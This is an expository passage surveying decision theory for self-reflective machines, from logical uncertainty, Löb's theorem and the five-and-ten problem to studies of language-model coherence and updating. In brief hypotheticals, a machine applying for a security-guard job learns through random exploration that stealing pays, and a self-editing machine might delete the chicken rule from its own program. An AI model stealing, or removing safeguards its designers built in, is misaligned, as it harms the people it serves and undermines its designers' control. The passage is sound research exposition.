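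*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* sharpens the conflict with a machine that has to write its own successor. The successor will play Omega's game with the millionth digit of π, and it will be fast enough to calculate the digit, but the present machine is not. The present machine only has to decide whether the successor will pay, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any machine that is willing to bet on digits of π at even odds will accept, and will write a successor that pays. If the digit is even, the successor has to pay, although with its computing power it can see this as easily as that 2 + 2 = 4.

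This version of the game may not be well defined. With a coin, Omega can find out what the machine would do on tails by running its program with "tails" as the input. But if the game uses a digit that is in fact odd, Omega has to determine what the machine would have done if it had calculated the digit and found it even, and no correct calculation has that result.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggests that Omega could alter the program, replacing the output of the part that calculates the digit with "even". This is straightforward if a single subroutine calculates the digit. If Omega instead had to determine what the machine would do if 1 were even, the change would affect almost everything the program does. The developer Wei Dai objected in the discussion that such questions have no objective answer, so the result depends on the details of Omega's code. This problem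 disappears if Omega only tells the machine that the digit is even and the machine does not check, because the digit is then an ordinary input.

Another suggestion is for Omega to compare the lengths of proofs. If "an even digit implies that the machine pays" has a much shorter proof than "an even digit implies that the machine does not pay", Omega should predict that the machine would pay. When the digit is odd, both statements are provable because a falsehood implies anything, but the shorter proof would presumably use the machine's program and not the falsehood. This method can fail if the digit is very easy to calculate, because the shortest proofs of both statements may then work by proving that the digit is odd.

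### A prior without the mathematics

Even if Omega's question has an answer, updateless choice is harder to define for mathematics than for observations. A machine can fix its credences before its first observation and then take as long as it likes to work out the best policy, because calculating does not reveal how the coin landed. But a machine learns mathematics by calculating. To compare two policies, it must do arithmetic and predict what other programs will do, and each result is a new mathematical fact.

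Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes the difficulty as a change in what the machine cares about. Before it knows the digit, the machine will give up money in the even case to gain more in the odd case. Once it learns the digit is even, it gives the odd case no weight. The earlier and later versions of the machine therefore have conflicting aims, and the earlier one has a reason to restrict what the later one can do. Preventing this would require what Benson-Tilsen calls a thin prior, a set of starting credences that can predict the consequences of policies and use later calculations, but does not absorb new mathematical facts while the machine is computing them.

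Logical inductors do not provide one. Their traders calculate digits of π and learn other mathematical facts while deciding what to buy, so a designer cannot remove one fact and keep the rest. An inductor also gives no reasonable answer about what its probabilities would have been if a finished calculation had come out differently. Even without the two-update problem, conditionalising on theorems instead would not be enough, because it removes the possibilities that the machine is supposed to keep weighing.

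The machine could stop its inductor on an early day and use that day's prices forever to choose its policy, including which calculations to run later and how to respond to their results. But early prices may be absurd, and if the designers wait for better ones, the inductor may already have learned the digit. Benson-Tilsen expects a machine built on a small, fixed set of beliefs like this would probably be stable, but only in a fairly trivial way. Its designers could say little about its behaviour except that it does whatever looked best when they fixed those beliefs.

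*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to give weight to impossible cases directly. It starts with complete theories, which assign true or false to every statement but may be inconsistent. The quality of a theory is the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check, so a consistent theory has quality 1. The quality of a statement is the highest quality of any theory that contains it. A false statement about a digit of π can then have quality above 0. The next step is difficult because Omega has to evaluate what the machine would do if the digit were different.

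Benson-Tilsen allows a designer to build some mathematical facts into the prior. If 2 + 2 = 4 is among them, the machine will rely on that fact in refusing to pay Omega, and no earlier version of it would have preferred otherwise. The conflict arises only for facts that the machine learns after it has fixed its prior, such as the 10,000th digit of π.

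## Choosing an action when the machine has beliefs about its own choice

A machine's own choice is also a mathematical fact, like the 10,000th digit of π. A program running on given inputs can produce only one output, so whether it will pay Omega is already logically determined, even if nobody has worked it out. A utility maximiser still has to compare all its options, so it must consider what would follow from actions it will not take.

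### The value of an action the machine will not take

When the machine decided whether to shut off the pipe, its choice had no bearing on whether there was a leak, so it could use the same credence for both actions. Outcomes often do depend on the action, and the simplest way to allow for this is to condition on it:

value of action a = sum over outcomes o of utility(o) × P(o given that the machine does a)

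Choosing the action with the highest value of this kind is called evidential decision theory, because it treats the action as evidence about the outcome. If the machine is certain that it will not do a, the conditional probability is 0/0. A logically omniscient machine that knows its program and its inputs has this problem with every action except the one it will take. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that less capable machines can also have this problem whenever they predict their own actions.

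A little uncertainty makes the ratio defined, but the ratio can still lead to a bad choice. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine a machine that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, and the machine goes right only if a ray has damaged its circuits, which reduces its payoff by 100. The machine reasons that if it goes right, it must be damaged, so going right is worth 10 − 100 = −90, and it goes left. Its credences are accurate, since only a damaged machine would go right, but that is true only because an undamaged machine reasons this way.

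Conditioning can also mislead a machine that has no idea what it will do. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a machine gives credence 0.004 to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the machine perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the machine will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. Once the message arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so the machine expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Averaged over the chance of a scandal, machines that pay lose about $100 million, compared with $600,000 for machines that refuse.

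### Löb's theorem

A machine could avoid conditional probabilities by proving what each action leads to. The main obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. The system can therefore prove the quoted claim only for sentences that it can prove anyway, even though the claim amounts to no more than trusting the system's own proofs.

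The argument uses the diagonal trick. Assume that the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".

1. Construct a sentence D that is equivalent to "if D has a proof, then S is true".
2. Suppose D has a proof. Then the system can also prove that D has a proof, and combining this with D gives a proof of S.
3. By the assumption, S is then true. So if D has a proof, S is true.
4. This conclusion is equivalent to D, so we have proved D.
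5. Since D has a proof, step 3 gives S.

The system can carry out all of this itself if its formula for "has a proof" meets three basic conditions, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* calls the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions. One of them is that whenever a sentence has a proof, the system can prove that the proof exists.

### The five-and-ten problem

A machine can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program and the rule that it gets whatever it takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the machine spends a long time searching for a proof of any sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds a proof where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

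If the search is long enough, a machine with this design takes 5, even though 10 is the default and gives more. Let M be the sentence "if the machine takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose M has a proof. The machine will find it and, since 5 is greater than 0, will take 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of M is true.
3. The second half is true as well. The machine does not take 10, and in classical logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true.
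4. So if M has a proof, M is true. The machine's proof system can establish this from the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, M has a proof. The machine finds it and takes 5.

There is no logical mistake here. M is true, but only in the way that "if 2 + 2 = 5, the machine gets a million dollars" is true. Logicians call such conditionals "vacuously true", and they are useless as advice. Further thought doesn't help, because the machine's choice makes M true. A time limit on the search doesn't necessarily help either. Löb's original theorem concerns proofs of any length, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

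The machine's choice depends on arbitrary details of its program. If it searched for a proof that 10 pays more and took 5 by default, the same reasoning would lead it to take 10. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a machine that acts on the shortest proof it can find about both actions. It takes 10 in this simple case because the straightforward proof is very short. But misleading proofs are also short, and they get only slightly longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the machine may find a misleading proof first.

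Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out what a machine does if it can look up whether any sentence has a proof. For each action, the machine goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove the action leads to. Suppose the list for taking 5 begins with 5, and the list for taking 10 begins with 0. If there were a proof that the machine will not take 10, every claim about what follows from taking 10 would have a proof. The machine would record 0 for that action and take 5, so the proof would be correct. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The only search order that guarantees the best choice, whatever the payoffs are, puts the highest possible payoff first for every action.

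### Taking any action it has proved it will not take

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) offers a more direct remedy. Before comparing payoffs, the machine checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev developed the idea with Vladimir Nesov, and they called it playing chicken with the universe.

If the proof system proves only truths, the check never succeeds, because the machine would do what the proof ruled out and make the proved statement false. There is therefore no proof that the machine will not take 10, so it can no longer reach M by that route. It proves that taking 5 pays 5 and taking 10 pays 10, so it takes 10.

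The chicken rule, by design, prevents the machine from predicting its own choice. Benson-Tilsen calls this unsatisfying and notes that a machine able to edit its program might delete the rule. The rule can also make the machine misjudge its options. Suppose the $10 note is worthless if there is a proof that the machine will not take it. No such proof exists, so a machine that just took the note would get $10. But a machine that reasons in ordinary arithmetic and follows the chicken rule can prove, again by Löb's theorem, that it will take the note only if the rule forces it to. In that case the note would be worthless, so the machine takes the $5.

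The rule is also hard to adapt to credences. The obvious counterpart is to take any action to which the machine assigns credence 0, but under the probabilistic reflection scheme this may only raise that credence infinitesimally above 0.

### A choice that depends on the probabilistic liar

Replacing proofs with credences removes some of the trouble Löb's theorem causes. The theorem is a serious obstacle for machines that must prove their actions meet some standard, but Stuart Armstrong had noticed that it does not block machines that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when machines keep their properties over time, for instance when they can rewrite themselves, and sketches positive results for expected utility maximisers.

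However, misleading conditionals can remain after the change. A reader responding to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gave an example that combines the five-and-ten problem with the probabilistic liar. Let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below 0.1". Action A yields 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true. Action B always yields 5.

Under the reflection scheme, the machine's credence in G must be exactly 0.1, for the same reason that its credence in W had to be 0.3. G is therefore false, and A would pay 10. The machine can't know its credence exactly, but using 0.1 as the probability of G still makes A worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. It should clearly choose A. But the following credences seem to be coherent and to satisfy the scheme:

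| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| G | 0.1 |
| The machine chooses A | 0 |
| The machine chooses B | 1 |
| G, given that it chooses B | 0.1 |
| G, given that it chooses A, by the machine's own estimate | more than 0.5 |

The last row is possible because the scheme lets the machine believe that its credence in choosing A is an infinitesimal number d, rather than exactly 0, and that its credence in "G, and I choose A" is 0.6d. Dividing the second by the first gives a credence of 0.6 in G if it chooses A. The machine then values A at 0.4 × 10 = 4, chooses B, and is right that it had almost no chance of choosing A. Its credence in G stays at 0.1, because d is too small to affect it.

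One might require the reflection scheme also to hold on the supposition that the machine chooses A. Another participant in the discussion explained that this is difficult because the machine would then know its credences almost exactly. It would therefore know that it valued B more highly and would not choose A, which contradicts the supposition.

Other credences lead to the right choice. If the machine is certain that it will choose A, and its credence in G given A is 0.1, it values A at 9 and does choose A. Neither coherence nor the reflection scheme favours these credences over the ones in the table. Coherence therefore does not ensure good choices, even for a machine that calculates its expected utilities correctly, so its designers need a further requirement.

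### Random exploration

The machine could occasionally take an action at random. If it tries each action often enough, no action has credence 0, and the machine's estimates come from experience. A machine that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly would soon learn that taking the $10 yields $10. If it usually takes the $10 but takes the $5 in 1% of rounds, exploring costs it five cents a round on average.

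Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows that without exploration, even a machine that relies on a logical inductor's prices may fail to correct the mistake and keep taking 5. Bets on what happens if it takes 10 are cancelled whenever it takes 5, so traders who undervalue 10 never lose money on them.

The machine must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. One way to prevent this is to make the machine take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, a probabilistic version of playing chicken.

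But a surprising action may have different results from a habitual one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a machine applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. If the machine steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may be unable to predict the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. The machine would then learn from experience that stealing is beneficial. But if stealing became its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see this in the program and not hire the machine.

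### Causal expectations

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The machine keeps its present credences about everything the action cannot influence, and changes only those about the action and its effects. It never has to divide by P(a). It takes the $10 note, and it refuses to pay the researcher because paying does not prevent a scandal. In the example with G, choosing A does not change the machine's credence in G, so A keeps its value of 9.

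To use this method, the machine needs a model of the world in which its action is a single item it can change. In reality, the action comes from many transistors, which may overheat if one choice takes more computation than another. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that the machine could always identify the best action using a model that omits such details.

The method also ignores logical links that are not causal. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be a copy's credence that the other will cooperate. By causal expectations, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so both copies defect and each gets 1 when it could have had 2. Many philosophers accept this as the rational result.

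Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reject it. They want the machine to treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Since both copies compute the same function, they cooperate. However, the machine then has to suppose that a computation gives a result it does not give, which raises the same difficulty as Omega's altered digit of π. Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory way to make such suppositions precise.

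*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that a bookmaker can exploit any machine whose expectations about what would happen if it acted differ from its conditional expectations, which is a reason to go back to conditional probabilities. But the post also presents the Troll Bridge puzzle as a real problem for conditional expectations. In the puzzle, the machine's goal is to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the machine crosses and the machine's proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the machine could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its proof system were inconsistent, and in that case the troll would blow up the bridge. So the claim is true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one. The machine therefore never crosses, even when its proof system is consistent and crossing would be safe.

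### Death in Damascus

Causal expectations can also leave a machine with no stable choice. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978, drawing it from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo. Death is waiting there because his appointment book contained a correct prediction of where the man would go.

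Suppose a machine is in his place, and the book is right 99% of the time about either city. If the machine expects to go to Aleppo, it also expects Death to be there, so Damascus looks safer. Once it leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. Any decision it reaches gives it a reason to make the opposite one, just as any credence in the probabilistic liar gave it a reason to change that credence.

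One response is to let the machine deliberate in small steps. Let x be its credence that it will go to Aleppo. Its credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), so by causal expectations its chances of survival are:

- in Aleppo: 0.99 − 0.98x
- in Damascus: 0.01 + 0.98x

If x is 0.9, these chances are about 0.11 and 0.89, so the machine should become less inclined to go to Aleppo. If x is below 0.5, it should become more inclined to go there. If its steps are small enough, it settles at 0.5, where both cities offer the same chance and it has no reason to adjust x further. This equilibrium exists because the chances vary continuously with x.

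The equilibrium determines how confident the machine should be, but the machine must still choose where to go. If it breaks the tie by a fixed rule in its program, the book's prediction will probably be right, and the machine's real chance of survival is 1%. If it tosses a coin that the book cannot predict, its chance is 50%.

In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed used this difference to argue against causal decision theory. Suppose the machine can buy such a coin for a small fee. Whatever x is, one of the cities seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival for free, so a machine that follows causal expectations never buys the coin. Yet half of those who buy it survive, and almost everyone else dies. Evidential decision theory recommends buying the coin, because it gives the machine only a 1% chance of survival if it chooses either city without one. Defenders of the causal theory reply that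 the intuition that the machine should pay is mistaken.

Learning from experience does not remove the instability either. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the value of each action from past rewards. They proved that the program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy. Neither always going to Aleppo nor always going to Damascus is ratifiable.

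### Choosing among self-consistent beliefs

Abram Demski has described a theory, FixDT (fixed-point decision theory), in which the machine chooses its beliefs as part of its decision. Scott Garrabrant named the theory and contributed many of the ideas. The machine starts with a function f that takes any credences it might adopt and returns the credences that would be accurate if it did. Credences p are self-consistent if f(p) = p. The machine considers only self-consistent credences and adopts the ones with the highest expected utility.

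For example, the yoga student in the handstand case has two self-consistent credences in success, 0 and 1. If she wants to succeed, FixDT recommends 1. Actions can work the same way. If a robot's hand takes whichever note the robot is certain it will take, then "I will take 5" and "I will take 10" are both self-consistent. The robot adopts the second because it is worth more. It never has to evaluate an action with credence 0, because it evaluates each action using the credences that make that action certain.

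FixDT requires f to be continuous so that self-consistent credences are guaranteed to exist. So for the probabilistic liar, the machine has to replace the jump at the threshold with a steep slope. This is a small limit on self-knowledge, like the one in the reflection scheme.

Learning f is the more serious difficulty. Suppose the yoga student wrongly thinks that 0 is the only self-consistent credence. She adopts it and fails, as she predicted. The correct theory also predicted that she would fail with a credence of 0, so her failure doesn't favor that theory over her own.

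Some self-consistent credences are easier to learn than others. For example, suppose a news service's forecasts of bank failures affect how depositors behave. A forecast of very few failures might be self-consistent, while any slightly higher forecast leads to more failures than it predicted. An honest forecaster who starts a little too high will keep raising the forecast until it predicts a panic, and that forecast is also self-consistent. The service could deliberately report lower numbers, but these would not be its credences, and its audience might correct for the bias.

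### Learning from promises kept

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without any value for actions that the machine does not take. Their machine faces a long series of decisions. It has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for taking it. The machine also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It must meet two requirements:

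- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the machine's own estimate, the machine must keep testing it by following its advice, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis recommends taking 10 and promises a reward of 10. This promise is always correct, so the machine can estimate less than 10 only finitely many times. After that, it always estimates at least 10, and since its estimates cannot be too high on average, it must take 10 in nearly every round. A hypothesis that recommends 5 can promise no more than 5 without being wrong. It cannot make the other note look worthless, as M did, because hypotheses promise rewards only for the options they recommend.

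Oesterheld and colleagues build such a machine using an auction. The hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and none can bid more than it has. The winner pays what it promised and receives the machine's reward. A hypothesis that exaggerates loses money and eventually can't afford to win. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another test.

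The approach also works for choices that undermine themselves. Suppose one option gives a certain reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the machine's program chooses the certain option and 0 otherwise. No deterministic and logically omniscient maximiser can exist here, because knowing its choice would always give it a reason to switch. The bounded machine learns that the second option gives 0 whenever it is chosen, so it takes the certain 0.5 in nearly every round. In a repeated Death in Damascus, with a fine in place of death, it would learn to pay a small fee for the coin, because it comes to value truly random options at their average reward. Oesterheld and colleagues do not require the machine to randomise when nobody offers it such an option. They consider that requirement implausible, partly because it can reduce the machine's actual rewards.

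All this holds only in the limit, so the theory gives no guidance for a single decision. The machine considers only the reward in the current round. It also has to keep testing bad advice, though less and less often, which is dangerous where one mistake could destroy it. And it needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no machine with the same time limit as its hypotheses could meet the requirements.

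When two of these machines play a game against each other, they may settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure alone. They can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory does not guarantee this. It does not guarantee coherent beliefs either. The machine estimates only its own rewards, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger requirement could also give it the coherence of a logical inductor.

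## How language models handle paradoxes and new evidence

Logical inductors and the bounded machine described by Oesterheld and colleagues exist mainly as mathematics, but language models already answer questions about paradoxes and revise their forecasts when users give them new information. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. At each step, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

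### What counts as a model's credence

A language model's token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. The model does not store a single number for, say, the claim that a patient has diabetes, so researchers have to choose a way of eliciting one. They can ask the model to state a probability, or they can ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability the model gives to "yes" as the first token of its answer. *BASIL* (2025) defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates that researchers elicit from it, and does not assume that these match anything inside the model.

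Different ways of measuring a model's credences can give different results. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They gave it short texts, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked in separate questions whether the label was X and whether it was not X. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.12 on average for the model's stated probabilities and by 0.29 for its first-token probabilities. The model rejected both a statement and its denial in 196 of 480 pairs, going by the first tokens.

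Li and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev missed the total by only 0.06, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

### Circular statements with exactly one solution

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested whether models can tell a real paradox from a puzzle that only looks like one. One of Bae's examples has three speakers:

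- A says that B's statement is true.
- B says that C's statement is false.
- C says that A's statement is false and B's statement is true.

Working through the statements in order leads in a circle, because A's depends on B's, B's depends on C's, and C's depends on both of the others. But the puzzle can be solved by trying both possibilities for A. If A's statement is true, then B's is true and C's is false, which fits because C wrongly says that A's statement is false. If A's statement is false, then B's is false and C's must be true, but C says that B's statement is true, which is a contradiction. So the only solution is that A and B are right and C is wrong. Bae compares this to the equation x = 2x − 3. Replacing x with 2x − 3 over and over never ends, yet x = 3 solves the equation.

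Each test problem had four to six statements, and models had to say whether one of them was true, false, underdetermined (it could be either) or inconsistent (the problem has no solution). The main comparison used 56 circular problems with exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" was always wrong.

Bae wrote a matched version of each problem that had the same solution but no circle, by replacing some of the references with fixed values. In the three-speaker example, one could replace C's statement with a plain falsehood. A solver could then work out that B is right, and so is A, without trial and error. Bae also rewrote each circular problem as a list of constraints that did not mention truth.

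| Version of the problem | Correct answers | "Inconsistent" answers, compared with the circular version |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | |
| Matched, without the circle | 72% | 31.0 percentage points fewer |
| List of constraints | 18% | 36.4 percentage points fewer |

The lists of constraints were harder than the circular problems, but models called them inconsistent much less often, so difficulty alone does not explain the mistake. Unusual wording does not explain it either, because every model rated the circular texts as more probable than the matched ones. The effect was about as large when the problems described registers that were on or off instead of statements that were true or false.

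Bae concludes that models treat truth claims they cannot settle step by step as contradictory. Kripke's theory of truth also evaluates sentences step by step, and it gives these circular statements no truth value. But having no truth value in Kripke's sense is different from having no solution, and the models treated the two as the same.

Qwen3-VL-8B made the same mistake with single sentences, such as "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false". This sentence is simply false. If it were true, it would be both true and false, which is impossible. Taking it as false leads to no contradiction, because what it claims is impossible. The model called all eight sentences of this kind inconsistent, although it correctly labelled every liar sentence inconsistent and every version of "this sentence is true" underdetermined.

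The effect varied a lot among the four open models. Gemma-2-9B answered "inconsistent" 57 percentage points more often on the circular problems than on the matched ones, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 44 points more often. The difference was only 12 points for both Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, and Llama-3.2-11B's could be due to chance. All four are far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Qwen3-VL-8B was the most accurate of the four and had one of the smallest effects, so stronger models may well do better, but Bae did not test any.

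Six statements have only 64 combinations of truth values, which a short program can check instantly. Bae recommends rewriting circular rules as constraints and giving them to an external solver. Asking the model itself to solve the constraints is less reliable. When a problem had no solution, models recognised this in 64% of the circular versions but only 16% of the constraint versions.

### Signs of truth and impossibility inside a model

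Bae also looked for the answer inside the models before they had written anything. Using true and false sums, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", Bae found a pattern of internal activity in each model that distinguishes true statements from false ones, then measured it at the end of each puzzle. The pattern should be stronger for a puzzle whose answer is "true" than for one whose answer is "false". With the matched puzzles, this happened in 69% to 85% of such comparisons, depending on the model. With the circular puzzles, it happened in 44% to 51%, which is no better than guessing.

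The pattern was nearly as uninformative for the lists of constraints, at 52% to 60%. Models therefore seem to wrongly report a contradiction only when the truth claims form a circle and the model has not yet worked out the answer. The evidence is only correlational, and a model might represent the answer in a form this method cannot detect.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, 85 statements based on 17 classic cases, including the liar paradox, a square circle and the ship of Theseus. The model had to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labelled 31 of the 32 paradoxes correctly, but mostly because it overused the "paradoxical" label. It also gave that label to 12 of the 24 plain contradictions and to 8 of the 17 ordinary statements, which described possible situations.

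The model's internal activity distinguished coherent statements from the rest better than its answers did, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 compared with 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Lee suggests that the model detects that something is wrong more easily than it identifies what is wrong. The study is small, though. Lee also wrote all the coherent statements as controls, so they may differ from the others in unintended ways.

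### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Schechter's principle about rational credence rules out a similar combination.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Moore's paradox on eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families and on Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's recent smaller models. They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely made a statement and asked whether the statement made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

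The models' answers also depended on the situation in which a sentence was spoken. If Robin is only reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet, adding "but I don't believe that" isn't odd. With reasoning turned on, this change raised acceptance of Moore's sentences by 53 percentage points and of ordinary sentences by only 6.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these judgements came from reasoning about Robin's beliefs. They asked each model what it would say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately which states a speaker of each sentence might be in. The answers were inconsistent. When the evidence showed that a claim was true but the speaker believed it was false, the models would only deny the claim. But when given Moore's sentence, they answered that its speaker could be in that state.

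Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the written reasoning from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5, so these models seem to have recalled a rule about this kind of sentence.

Bae, Lee and Zheng's group did not ask a model for its credence in a sentence about that credence, so their results do not show how a language model would respond to the probabilistic liar.

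### Betting against a model's forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could be certain of winning from 15 models. They gave each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for probabilities about the next day's return, with each question in a new conversation. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave these probabilities, with returns measured in standard deviations:

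- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 on each narrow range for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps 3.34 cents.

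Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a bettor could be certain of making against each model's probabilities for each set of 14 related questions. The average ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. All the other models were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, recent predecessors of the strongest models of late 2026. A more capable model is therefore not always more coherent. However, the more coherent models tended to make more accurate forecasts.

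GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the forecasts less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Asking all 14 questions in one conversation almost eliminated the profit. The model's answers were identical in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence.

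Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern in forecasts about politics, technology and other topics. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 sets of related questions. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the models' answers usually allowed a Dutch book. When they asked a whole set in one conversation, only 10% of Gemini's sets and one of Gemma's allowed one. These models can apparently apply the basic rules of probability when they can see their earlier answers, but nothing keeps their answers consistent between conversations.

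Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that the way models learn partly explains why their credence in a claim can depend on how a question is worded. Suppose half the writers in a model's training data assert a claim and the other half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 80% of the time, and those who deny it write casually 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a credence of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual. If the model bets at these odds, a bettor can use casual language to buy a ticket from it for 20 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, use formal language to sell the ticket back for 80 cents, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

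More data of the same kind would not help, because training rewards accurate prediction of each text and never compares the same claim across styles. The model's answers are correct as predictions about authors and become a problem only when someone uses them as credences about the world.

Dragonevskiy therefore trained small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to avoid losing such bets. In one experiment, this cut by about a hundredfold the guaranteed profit from betting on a claim and its denial, but half the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a reward for answers that matched the facts fixed this problem. The largest model was nearly coherent on most questions only because it was almost certain of its answers. Credences of 1 in a claim and 0 in its denial are coherent even if the claim is false.

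### Updating on evidence

A model can be coherent at every moment and still update badly. To test updating, Filbry and colleagues created ProteinWorld, a set of imaginary worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The names and numbers are invented, so a model cannot rely on memorised facts. The model receives the starting probabilities and the full statistical rules of the world, chooses experiments, and reports new probabilities after each result. An exact Bayesian program calculates what the probabilities should be.

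Without reasoning, five open models departed far from Bayes' rule, even in a simple version of ProteinWorld where a formula gives the answer. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. These errors also affected which experiments they chose. When the exact program chose its own experiments, its final probability for the correct protein was on average more than 30 percentage points higher than any model's.

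With reasoning, the three newest of these models, two from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen 3.6, came close to the exact probabilities in the simple version. Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact program did. The remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. Filbry and colleagues also had Gemma 4 31B play twenty questions about animals and compared its updates with its own estimates of how likely each answer was. The updates stayed mostly consistent with those estimates for up to ten questions.

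In a hard version of ProteinWorld, the probabilities have no simple formula, so a program has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but could not run one, so it either made up the results or used crude approximations. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and performed about as well as the exact program.

None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026, so current models with the same tools can probably do these calculations too. Filbry and colleagues still recommend explicitly recording a model's credences, because a new conversation might otherwise start from different ones.

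ProteinWorld supplies the likelihoods, meaning how probable each result is under each hypothesis, but in most real problems a model has to estimate these itself. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others followed a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

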